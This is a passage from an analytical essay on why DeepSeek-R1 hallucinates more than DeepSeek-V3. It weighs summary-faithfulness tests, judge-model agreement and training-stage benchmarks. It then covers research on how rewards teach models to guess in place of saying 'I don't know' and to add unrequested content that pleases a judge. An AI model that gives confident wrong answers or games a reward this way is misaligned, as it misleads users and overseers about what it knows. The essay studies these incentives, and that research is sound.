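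To see how common they were, Vectara randomly chose 50 articles where HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. Five people then reviewed the summaries.

| Annotators' verdict | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 46 | 19 |
| of which benign | 33 | 7 |
| of which not benign | 13 | 12 |

The annotators compared summaries on which HHEM had already given opposite verdicts, mostly against R1, so the 46 and 19 aren't overall hallucination rates, and the 92% figure doesn't apply to R1's summaries in general. For every 1,000 articles, HHEM flagged 143 of R1's summaries and 39 of V3's. If those two sets did not overlap, 182 articles would have opposite verdicts, and the flagged summary would be R1's in 143 of them, or 79%. Any overlap would raise that share. A random draw of 50 such articles should therefore contain about 39 or more in which HHEM had flagged R1's summary and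 passed V3's.

The selection probably also raised the proportion of benign cases. If HHEM is unusually sensitive to small true additions, using it to choose pairs will bring in many summaries that contain them. Vectara acknowledges that this may have inflated R1's benign share, which was 33 out of 46.

The bottom row of the table is more informative. The selection worked against R1, so R1 should have had more serious hallucinations too, but it had only one more than V3 (13 compared with 12). Benign additions account for the other 26 of its 27 extra hallucinations. A sample of 50 can't establish that the models made serious errors equally often, and it leaves out every article on which HHEM gave both models the same verdict. But it gives little sign that R1 invented falsehoods more often than V3, and the small gap in the judge models' results is consistent with that.

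The annotators' judgments also give some idea of how reliable the headline figures are. They agreed with HHEM on 88% of R1's summaries and 70% of V3's. If these rates refer to the same 50 pairs, HHEM passed at least 40 of V3's summaries, and the annotators found hallucinations in about three in ten of those. HHEM also missed hallucinations in several of R1's summaries. Both models' published hallucination rates are probably too low for articles like these, where a writer is tempted to add something, and the true ratio between the rates could be larger or smaller than four.

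### A judge that hardly notices

Vectara then asked how well a language model would do as the detector, using three prompts.

| Method | Agreement on R1 | Agreement on V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question: does this contain hallucinations? | 14% | 63% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 17% | 67% |
| With reasoning about each sentence in turn | 78% | 62% |
| HHEM | 88% | 70% |

The annotators considered 8% of R1's summaries and 62% of V3's in the sample free of hallucination, so a judge that passed every summary would have agreed with them at those rates. The plain prompt did barely better. HHEM agreed with the annotators on 88% of R1's summaries, but a judge that failed every R1 summary would have agreed on 92%. Only the prompt that made the judge examine each sentence separately clearly improved the results, and even it was sometimes too harsh on V3.

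The failure of the plain prompt matters more to the reward explanation than which detector did better. A judge model told only to look for mistakes would probably not have flagged "South Korean" and "animated". DeepSeek used V3 to compare two answers, and V3's own world knowledge would have confirmed both words. Training on such verdicts would not discourage true additions, and it would encourage them if the judge gave even slight credit for completeness.

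### Was it the reasoning?

Vectara also tested whether R1's chain of thought caused the hallucinations. It inserted R1's reasoning for each article into V3's prompt and told V3 to use it to write a concise summary. V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. If the reasoning had been full of details from outside the article, V3 should have copied some of them and hallucinated more. When Vectara added only the words "Let's think step-by-step" to V3's prompt, the rate fell to 1.5%.

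This counts against TechNode's suggestion that long chains of reasoning cause the problem. The test is imperfect, because a request for a concise summary leaves less room for additions, and V3 may have ignored outside details that R1 would have used. The experiment also tests the reasoning R1 writes, and provides little evidence about the effects of the training that taught R1 to reason. That training changed the weights that produce the final answer, so it could have altered how R1 summarises even if the chain of thought is harmless.

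R1 seems to make these additions mainly when it turns its notes into an answer. That fits the reward explanation fairly well, because DeepSeek's helpfulness reward scored only the final answer. It fits the imitation explanation just as well, because R1's fine-tuning examples had already taught it to consider what users need but haven't asked for. For example, someone who asks for a summary of a passage about *Weekly Idol* may well need to be told what *Weekly Idol* is.

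The same post's figures for other companies make a cause peculiar to DeepSeek less likely. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had a hallucination rate of 3.0% under HHEM, while QwQ-32B-Preview, the reasoning model listed beside it, had 16.1%, a jump at least as large as DeepSeek's. The rate for Google's pair of models rose only from 1.3% to 1.8%. Alibaba may have used a similar judge, so the comparison weakens the case against DeepSeek's particular reward more than the case against judge-based rewards in general.

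### A second test, from Hong Kong

The University of Hong Kong's business school tested R1 and V3 independently of Vectara and scored them on both kinds of hallucination. Its *港大經管學院最新發佈* ranks the models on a scale where higher is better. It also lists several other models both with and without a thinking mode, which gives some context for R1's result.

| Comparison | Factual score | Faithfulness score |
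|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: V3 → R1 | 49 → 52 | 80 → 68 |
| Claude 4 Opus: standard → thinking | 64 → 73 | 96 → 92 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro: standard → thinking | 57 → 60 | 88 → 84 |
| Qwen 3: standard → thinking | 51 → 55 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT-5: automatic → thinking | 68 → 72 | 100 → 100 |

R1 was less faithful than V3 but slightly better on facts. If a tendency to invent things had spread from R1's stories to its factual answers, we would expect a lower factual score. In the other pairs too, thinking was associated with a higher factual score and a faithfulness score that was the same or slightly lower, so R1 stands out only for how much its faithfulness dropped.

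The size of that difference may not mean much. Every faithfulness score in the table is a multiple of four, as it would be if the test had 25 equally weighted questions. If it did, R1 got 17 right and V3 got 20, and a difference of three questions could easily be luck. The comparison is also less controlled than the others in the table, because R1 and V3 are separately trained models rather than two modes of one model.

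HKU Business School's English-language announcement describes DeepSeek's control of hallucination as relatively weak but concludes that reasoning models generally avoid hallucination better than general-purpose ones. One of the school's published sample questions asks for the line before "Alone, a stranger in a foreign land" in a famous Chinese poem. That is the poem's first line, so a model that always supplies an answer will get the question wrong. The sample wrong answer names the poem and its author, Wang Wei, and gives another line from the poem as the missing one.

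### R1's scores at each stage of training

The best evidence of when a habit appeared is the benchmark scores that Guo and colleagues published for successive versions of R1, since summaries and rankings can show only what the finished model does. Dev1 is the model after the cold start, Dev2 after the first round of reinforcement learning, and Dev3 after the second round of fine-tuning. The last column gives the scores after the final stage, the only one with a preference reward.

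| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| SimpleQA | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 66.4 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| DROP | 89.1 | 89.8 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |

AlpacaEval, like Arena-Hard, relies on a judge model's comparisons. The two SimpleQA tests consist of short factual questions that a model must answer from memory. DROP tests whether a model can answer questions about a paragraph it is given.

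The final stage raised R1's AlpacaEval score by more than 25 points, so the preference reward, or something that came with it, greatly increased R1's appeal to judges. English SimpleQA also rose by 5.2 points, while Chinese SimpleQA fell by 3.2; we might expect factual accuracy to fall if R1 had become more appealing by becoming less truthful. English SimpleQA changed most in earlier stages, which used no preference reward, and the final model scored almost the same as R1-Zero, which was trained with rule-based rewards alone. DROP rose by 3.5 points in the last stage, so R1 did not become worse at reading a source, although DROP's short answers leave little room for unrequested context.

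This is some evidence against a general loss of factual knowledge. It can't isolate the effect of the preference reward, because the final stage changed several things together. Rule-based training ran throughout, and the table has no column for the model at step 1,300, when the preference reward began. The published scores would be the same if rule-based training had raised SimpleQA from 24.9 to, say, 33 by then and the preference reward had lowered it to 30.1, or if the preference reward had produced the entire gain.

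The final stage also included a safety reward, which could explain some of the fall in accuracy on Chinese questions. A model that has learned to refuse more questions will give fewer correct answers without making anything up.

A second limitation is that SimpleQA's published score is the share of correct answers, which doesn't distinguish false answers from honest refusals. Here are three imaginary models, each asked 100 questions.

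| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the final stage | 25 | 45 | 30 |
| After it, if bolder | 30 | 65 | 5 |
| After it, if more careful | 30 | 30 | 40 |

Both of the later models would show the same five-point gain, even though one makes 20 more false statements than before and the other makes 15 fewer. Since reward models tend to penalise hedging, there is a real possibility that R1 became bolder and made more false statements, and its rising score does not rule this out.

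Research on other models does not settle the question either. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) finds that models trained with both a cold start and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards generally hallucinate less on fact-seeking tasks. R1 was trained this way, and its better score on English SimpleQA fits the pattern. But the finding does not cover the preference reward also used to train R1, or R1's habit of adding true context to summaries.

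### A reward for completeness fits better than a reward for fiction

The details R1 added to Vectara's passages are hard to describe as imaginative. It added a nationality, a kind of film, a plant and a disease, which are classifications a careful editor might insert for a reader without background knowledge, and none of them adds imagery or drama. TechNode's idea that R1 fabricates to confirm users' biases does not fit either, since a request to summarise a paragraph about a grow house gives the model no bias to confirm. Mendelevitch's account fits slightly better, because the ability to stick to a source could decay if training neglects it. But general decay should also have produced more misreadings and contradictions, and the annotators found almost the same number of serious hallucinations in both models' summaries.

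A reward for completeness predicts the pattern quite well. V3's instructions as a judge included considering whether an answer was missing important information, and an answer that explains what *Weekly Idol* is looks more complete than one that does not. The explanation adds only two words, so it hardly conflicts with the demand for concision, and V3 would also have known that it was true. This preference would be sensible in most conversations. It is a fault only when the task is to report only what a text contains, and DeepSeek's published account does not mention a reward for adding nothing to the text.

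This version of the explanation makes weaker assumptions about the three links than the original does. It doesn't require the judge to prefer false statements to true ones, or even to confuse them. It also doesn't require a habit to carry over from poems to factual answers, because the same reward model scored factual answers directly. But it explains less, because it would account for much of R1's high rate in a faithfulness test but gives no reason to think that R1 made more false statements.

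R1's users did complain of false answers, and completeness could lead to these too, because a model that always adds context will sometimes lack the knowledge to add it correctly. The first example of hallucination in *DeepSeek与AI幻觉*, a slide deck from Tsinghua University (张, 2025), is a response to a request for cases of DeepSeek's use in finance. The answer described a leading bank that had cut its bad-loan ratio by 4.2 percentage points and a broker that had reduced the risk of data leaks by 90%. Such figures make an answer look thorough, and a judge without a search engine would struggle to refute them. But the slide labels the answer only "DeepSeek", and a single example without a matching answer from V3 can't show that R1's training made such inventions more common.

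Completeness also fits best only when compared with the other rewards. R1 could have learned to supply unrequested context through imitation, before the reward model scored anything, or through long practice on problems that require outside knowledge. The final model's behaviour doesn't show which of these causes was responsible.

### The experiment that would decide it

An ablation, in which researchers repeat a training run with one ingredient removed and compare the results, could test whether the reward for open-ended tasks caused R1's hallucinations. The right starting point is R1's checkpoint at step 1,300 of the final stage, just before DeepSeek introduced the preference reward. Every run would then continue for 400 steps with the same mathematics and code problems and the same safety reward, and would differ only in how it used the helpfulness reward.

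| Run | Helpfulness prompts scored by the reward model |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | All |
| No preference | None: every answer gets the same score |
| Imagination only | Stories, poems and role-play |
| Facts only | Factual questions and editing |

If every answer gets the same score, the reward has no effect because every advantage from it is zero, but the model still trains on the same prompts. Any remaining effect of those prompts would come from the format and language rewards, which all the runs share.

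Comparing the full recipe with the no-preference run would show whether the reward contributed to R1's hallucinations at all. If both added as much to summaries as the released R1 does, the cause would be earlier, in imitation or in the rule-based training. If only the full recipe did, the imagination-only run would test the disputed step. If training on stories and poems alone led the model to insert unsupported details into summaries and biographies, that would show the habit spreads from one kind of writing to another. If the facts-only run added the same kind of details and the imagination-only run did not, the cause would be scoring factual answers without a reference, not the humanities tasks.

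A further run could keep all the prompts but use a different reward model, trained on the same pairs relabelled for accuracy using sources. That would separate the effect of V3's preferences from that of preference training itself. If hallucination fell with the new labels, it would mean that the original labels were the cause.

The measurements would have to avoid the weaknesses of the existing ones. Annotators should see a random sample of summaries without knowing which run produced them, and should separate true additions from false ones. Factual questions need separate counts of right, wrong and declined answers. The models should also write some longer pieces, such as biographies, with claims that can be checked one at a time, because short quiz answers leave no room for embellishment. By the usual statistical standards, about 120 summaries from each model would be enough to detect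 a gap as large as the one measured with HHEM. Detecting the smaller gap measured with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would take about 2,900 from each.

The training would take little compute by the standards of R1's developers. If the final stage kept the earlier batch size of 512 outputs, each run would need about 205,000 outputs, less than 4% of what R1-Zero's training required. The main obstacle for anyone else is getting the checkpoint at step 1,300, where the training would start. DeepSeek has released R1-Zero, the finished R1 and several smaller models, but not that checkpoint.

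Outsiders can still run a rougher test on R1-Zero, whose training included neither the preference reward nor any imitation of chatbot answers. If R1-Zero added as many true details to its summaries as R1, neither could be necessary to cause this behavior. A low rate would be harder to interpret, because the lack of either or both could explain it. R1-Zero is also poor at following instructions, scoring 46.6 on the IF-Eval benchmark against R1's 83.3, so annotators would have to distinguish a summary that adds context from one that doesn't follow the request.

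## What else in reasoning training raises or lowers hallucination?

Researchers have proposed several ways that rewards for mathematics and code alone could make a model state more falsehoods. R1-Zero could therefore have learned to make things up even though DeepSeek never rewarded it for essays or poems. DeepSeek used the same kind of rewards for R1, so any of these mechanisms could have added to R1's hallucinations, regardless of which answers V3 preferred as a judge.

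### Rewarding only the final answer

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, attribute hallucination to the usual verifiable reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. In their analysis, this reward leads to high-variance gradients, forced randomness and false local optima.

A gradient is the change to the weights that an update aims for. Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability $p$. In the simplest algorithm, a wrong output contributes nothing to the gradient, and a correct one contributes a push towards itself. Li and Ng show that the variance of the gradient is then about

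$$p(1-p)\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*|x) \rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y^*|x)$ is the policy's probability of writing a correct answer $y^*$ to the prompt $x$, and the double bars give the size of the push. In absolute terms, this variance is largest at $p = 0.5$. Li and Ng call it extremely high when $p$ is small, which is true relative to the average push. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ times the mean, so it equals the mean when the policy solves half its attempts and is about 10 times the mean when it solves one in a hundred. On hard problems, most outputs therefore don't change the policy, and a rare success changes it a lot.

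Under GRPO, this could reinforce a falsehood. If one output in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. Suppose the question is where the first woman to win a Nobel Prize was born, and the only output that answers Warsaw also falsely states that Marie Curie studied in Kraków. Every token in that output gets the +3.87, so training strongly reinforces the false claim.

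The second problem concerns entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different outputs. Li and Ng argue that a policy has to keep trying varied outputs to find the ones that earn a reward, so successful training must keep entropy above some minimum, and that this variety includes wrong answers. For example, a model may favour the right year but still give a wrong one in 30% of its answers.

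This part of the theory seems weak, because training may need randomness to succeed without leaving much of it in the finished model. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning lowers entropy, sometimes until the policy hardly explores. If this usually happens, leftover randomness can't explain much of a finished model's error.

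The third problem arises when the policy gives the same wrong answer every time. All its outputs then score 0, so the gradient is zero and training doesn't correct the mistake. Li and Ng call this a spurious local optimum, but "plateau" is a better description, since the reward there is the lowest possible. The zero gradient explains why training can leave a confident error in place, but not why a model would acquire one.

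All three arguments apply to wrong answers of any kind, including those in mathematics, which reasoning training clearly reduces. The theory alone therefore can't show that reasoning models make more false statements.

To measure that, Li and Ng compared models with and without reasoning training on three tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese. In the part of HaluEval they used, the model is given a question with two answers and has to pick the true one. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct responses for some of the models.

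| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |

R1 does clearly worse than V3 on all three tests. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 does better than GPT-4o on all three, so reasoning training does not always lower scores. The largest drops are also hard to attribute to final-answer rewards. The small model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scores far below an ordinary Qwen model of the same size, but DeepSeek trained it to imitate R1's outputs, with no reinforcement learning of its own.

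The small model's HaluEval score of 11.6% can't come from ignorance alone, because random guessing between two answers would score about 50%. The prompt asked for the final answer inside special tags, and many of the model's outputs probably broke off or ignored the format. The same problems could explain some of R1's drop.

Li and Ng also read 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. Most of R1's errors came from a wrong step in its reasoning. The next most common was correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer. In some cases, R1 had enough to answer correctly but kept reasoning until it reached a wrong answer. The sample contains no questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong, so it can't show whether R1's reasoning causes more errors than it prevents.

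Their training experiments are better evidence for the mechanism. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, rewarding factually supported steps as well as the final answer gave better HaluEval results throughout the run than rewarding the final answer alone. Feedback on the steps evidently helps, but the comparison doesn't show whether final-answer rewards made the model worse than it was before training.

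### Unlearning "I don't know"

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) provides cleaner evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics makes models less likely to respond that they don't know. The "tax" is the loss of refusals that comes with better mathematics. Shi, Zhao and Song tested the same four small models before and after training, which avoids the confusion of comparing different companies' products.

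To get problems that look solvable but aren't, they first had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems in one of five ways: delete a key fact, make one ambiguous, add an impossible condition, ask about something not in the problem, or remove the question. In one original problem, a list of consecutive whole numbers, beginning with 1, is written on a blackboard. Someone erases one number, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The erased number must be 7. Without the words "beginning with 1", the answer could still be 7 (if the list runs from 1 to 69), but it could also be 37 (if the list runs from 27 to 44). A model with standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

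Two of the researchers checked 300 samples, a job they thought too hard for hired annotators, and found that about 87% of o3-mini's rewrites were properly unanswerable.

After training on ordinary, solvable problems, all four models refused fewer unanswerable questions, even though every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% after. In the worst cases, the refusal rate fell by more than 80%.

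The reward is enough to explain this, even without a judge model. On a solvable problem, a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Refusing therefore never earns more than answering, and whenever another attempt at the same problem succeeds, training makes the refusal less likely. If every training problem has an answer, the policy is never trained on a case where it should have refused.

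Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. In each cell below, the first figure is for standard training and the second for the 10% mix.

| Model | Refusals, word problems | Refusals, factual questions | Accuracy, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
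| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

Three of the four models learned to refuse most unanswerable questions, but their scores in school mathematics fell by two to five percentage points. On a harder competition, the three Qwen models lost between seven and ten points. The smallest model needed more unanswerable problems in its training, and refused about 90% of the time once they made up 30% of the mix. A share of 1% had little effect on any of the models. At 50%, refusal rates were very high, but Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems dropped from about 55% to 45%.

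The models were trained only on mathematics, so the results on factual questions show that a habit learned on one kind of task had spread to another, as the proposed explanation for R1 requires. The tests are too narrow to support Shi and colleagues' view that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. All the factual questions were unanswerable (such as "where are all aliens located?"), and all the answerable ones were in mathematics, so a model that had started to refuse nearly every factual question would also score 99%.

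R1's rule-based rewards have the same structure as the standard training here, so they could have made R1 bolder with facts it didn't know.

### Why guessing pays

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) extends the point from rewards to tests. On a test that counts only correct answers, a model that guesses 10 September for a birthday it hasn't learned has a 1 in 365 chance of getting credit, while one that answers "I don't know" gets none. Such a test will therefore rank a model that always guesses above one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

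Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It knows the answers to 20 and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly on each of the others. If it declines whenever it is unsure, it gets 20 right and none wrong. If it guesses instead, it gets about 28 right and 72 wrong, so it scores higher on accuracy. But if the scoring deducts a point for each wrong answer, guessing scores about −44, while declining still scores 20.

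More generally, let a correct answer earn 1 point, declining earn 0 and a wrong answer cost $c$ points. A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

$$p - c\,(1-p)$$

The expected score from guessing is above zero when $p > c/(1+c)$. With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a one-point penalty, guessing is worthwhile only if the model is more than 50% sure, and with a three-point penalty, it must be more than 75% sure.

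OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The first three rows below are OpenAI's percentages, and the last row applies a one-point penalty to them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Declined | 52 | 1 |
| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the newer model but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Out of every 100 questions, the newer model declines to answer 51 more and gets only two fewer right, so most of the answers it withheld would evidently have been wrong. The two models differ in many ways, however, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the change.

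OpenAI says that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. They influence developers, who compare their models on public leaderboards and so have reason to prefer training that improves their scores. The link is more direct in reinforcement learning, because the algorithm trains the model to raise its score. Reward models that give lower scores to hedged answers, like those Fein and colleagues tested, further encourage guessing.

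The same post traces the underlying errors to pretraining. A model can learn spelling from enough text because spelling follows patterns. A pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out if it has rarely or never seen the date. Reinforcement learning has little effect on whether the model knows such a fact, but it strongly affects whether the model answers when it doesn't know.

### Full and partial training

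*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* finds that the effect of reasoning training on hallucination depends on the training recipe. The paper compares reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA. It groups the reasoning models by whether their developers used imitation of long reasoning chains (a cold start), reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or both. The table shows accuracy for two examples of each.

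| Training | Comparison | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Imitation only | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
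| Imitation only | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |

All four models with the full recipe improved on both tests, by 0.6 to 4.7 points. Every partially trained model got worse on at least one test, some by a lot.

The size of the weight changes doesn't fit the idea that partial training overwrote the models' knowledge. DeepMath-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning only, lost 20 points on TriviaQA although its weights barely changed. The weights of GLM-4-Z1-32B changed almost 300 times as much on average, and it improved.

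The paper points instead to two faults in the chains of thought. In one, the model repeats the same flawed idea in slightly different words, sometimes until it reaches its length limit without giving an answer. In the other, the final answer contradicts the reasoning. One distilled model concluded in its reasoning that Freddie Keppard founded a jazz band, the Red Hot Peppers, then answered "Fred Hager". The paper gives Keppard as the correct answer, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's. On SimpleQA, 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers contained the repetition and 4.6% the contradiction, compared with 5.6% and 1.0% for GLM-4-Z1-32B.

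These faults explain some of the damage, but "hallucination" may be the wrong word for it. A model that repeats itself until it reaches its length limit has failed the question without asserting anything false. Such failures probably account for a good part of MiMo's fall from 45.4 to 15.5 on TriviaQA, because the fall is so large.

Partial training also made confidence a poorer guide to accuracy. The researchers asked each question ten times and measured the model's confidence as the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose by between 0.015 and 0.073 for three partially trained models, and fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for the fully trained GLM model. The paper also reports that the partially trained models' internal activations had lost information about whether their answers were likely to be right. That result is hard to use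 because nine of the ten figures printed for it are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, which looks like a copying error.

The evidence for the full recipe is weaker than the table suggests, because only one of the four comparisons, GLM-4-32B, is between a model and the base it came from. Its gains are 0.6 and 2.7 points. R1 is compared with V3, a finished assistant, because running V3-Base was too expensive. Qwen3-32B is one model with its thinking switched on or off, so that comparison measures the effect of thinking before answering, not of training. The fourth model's starting point was never public. The researchers acknowledge that they studied released models and did not control the training.

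### Opposite results for the same two models

Li and Ng found R1 8 to 19 points less truthful than V3, while *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* found it 2 to 5 points more accurate. Hu and colleagues conclude that evidence of more hallucination in reasoning models is growing, but that the effect of the full training recipe is still debated. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what counts as a failure on each test.

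| Test | Task | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Answer a question that invites a misconception | A false answer |
| HaluEval | Pick the true one of two answers | The wrong pick |
| SimpleQA and TriviaQA accuracy | Recall a fact | A wrong answer or "I don't know" |
| Unanswerable problems | Notice that there is no answer | Any answer |

Answering "I don't know" counts as truthful on TruthfulQA but as a failure in SimpleQA accuracy. A model that stops giving that answer can therefore score lower on TruthfulQA and higher on SimpleQA without knowing any more or less. This would reconcile R1's results on the two tests, and it would fit the drop in refusals that Shi and colleagues measured. It can't explain the HaluEval result, because there the model has to choose between two answers. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation by counting R1's refusals on TruthfulQA and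 SimpleQA.

The two papers also agree on more than their headlines suggest. Both find that small models trained only to imitate R1 do badly, and in Li and Ng's results, o1 compares with GPT-4o as the other paper would predict. The models Shi and colleagues trained had no cold start, so they belong with the partial recipes. The papers still disagree about a handful of large models, especially R1, whose developers changed many things at once.

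None of these tests involves summarising a text, the task where R1's reputation for hallucinating began. Learning to guess would explain why a model gives wrong answers to questions it can't answer, but it doesn't obviously explain why a model would add to a summary that *Weekly Idol* is a South Korean television show.

### How often the models of late 2026 guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measures guessing directly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives their number as 3,000. The company defines the hallucination rate as

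$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among questions the model did not answer correctly. By this formula, the SimpleQA results above would give 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini.

Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at its highest reasoning effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In October, Artificial Analysis measured rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

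A model can have a high hallucination rate and still answer most questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fable answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is 12 of the 21 in every 100 that it did not get right, so its hallucination rate must be about 57%. The model with the best net score therefore guessed more often than not on questions it could not answer correctly. By contrast, LFM3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, had a rate of 8%. OpenAI gives a reason for such results in its post: a model that has learned no Māori can easily say so, while one that has learned a little has to estimate whether its answer is likely to be right.

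The spread shows that reasoning training need not make a model guess habitually, since all four of the models with rates from 4% to 59% can reason at length before they answer. The rate can also vary widely between a developer's successive models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate 38 points below that of Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis put the two models' accuracy at 55% and 56%, so the rate evidently fell because Google had made the model answer less often, rather than because it knew more.

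It is much harder to say which training choice made the difference. These companies do not publish recipes as detailed as DeepSeek's, so Google may have rewarded refusals, penalised errors, or done something else. Some of the variation isn't due to training, since the same model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a rate of 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort. The questions a model fails also depend on what it knows, so the rates for a strong model and a weak one describe behaviour on different questions. OpenAI's apparent worsening from 51% to 59% may mean little, because Artificial Analysis removed questions between the two measurements that had become too easy.

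Developers' own figures can differ greatly from these. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% within hours. The same revision lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for Astra. Both companies found that Astra hallucinated less than Sol, but they disagreed widely on the size of the improvement.

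The rates are also weak evidence about rewards for writing. A model can decline to answer a single question about one of Marie Curie's letters, but when writing her biography, it may invent a detail to fill a gap without facing a question that it could refuse.

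## What rewards for open-ended writing work better than a single overall judgement?

A single score for a biography of Marie Curie doesn't show how much an invented remark lowered the score. Researchers have tried splitting the score into criteria, having the judge write out its reasons first, setting conditions the writing must meet however good the prose is, and retraining the judge as the writer improves. People usually prefer the resulting writing to what the same model wrote before training, but very few of the experiments checked whether the writing was true.

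### Splitting the score into criteria

A rubric replaces one large question about quality with a list of smaller ones, most with yes-or-no answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such lists for about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number in science. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote about seven criteria on average, labelling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In the rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours is essential, while explaining what the patient's base deficit indicates is optional.

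A judge model then checks a response against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They worded the pitfalls positively, so a response earns the points by avoiding the error. If the only criterion is that the final answer is correct, the formula gives the usual verifiable reward for mathematics.

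They also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This is still a single judgement, but the rubric guides it, and it gave the best results overall. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on ratings made without a rubric.

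| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating alone | 23.9% |
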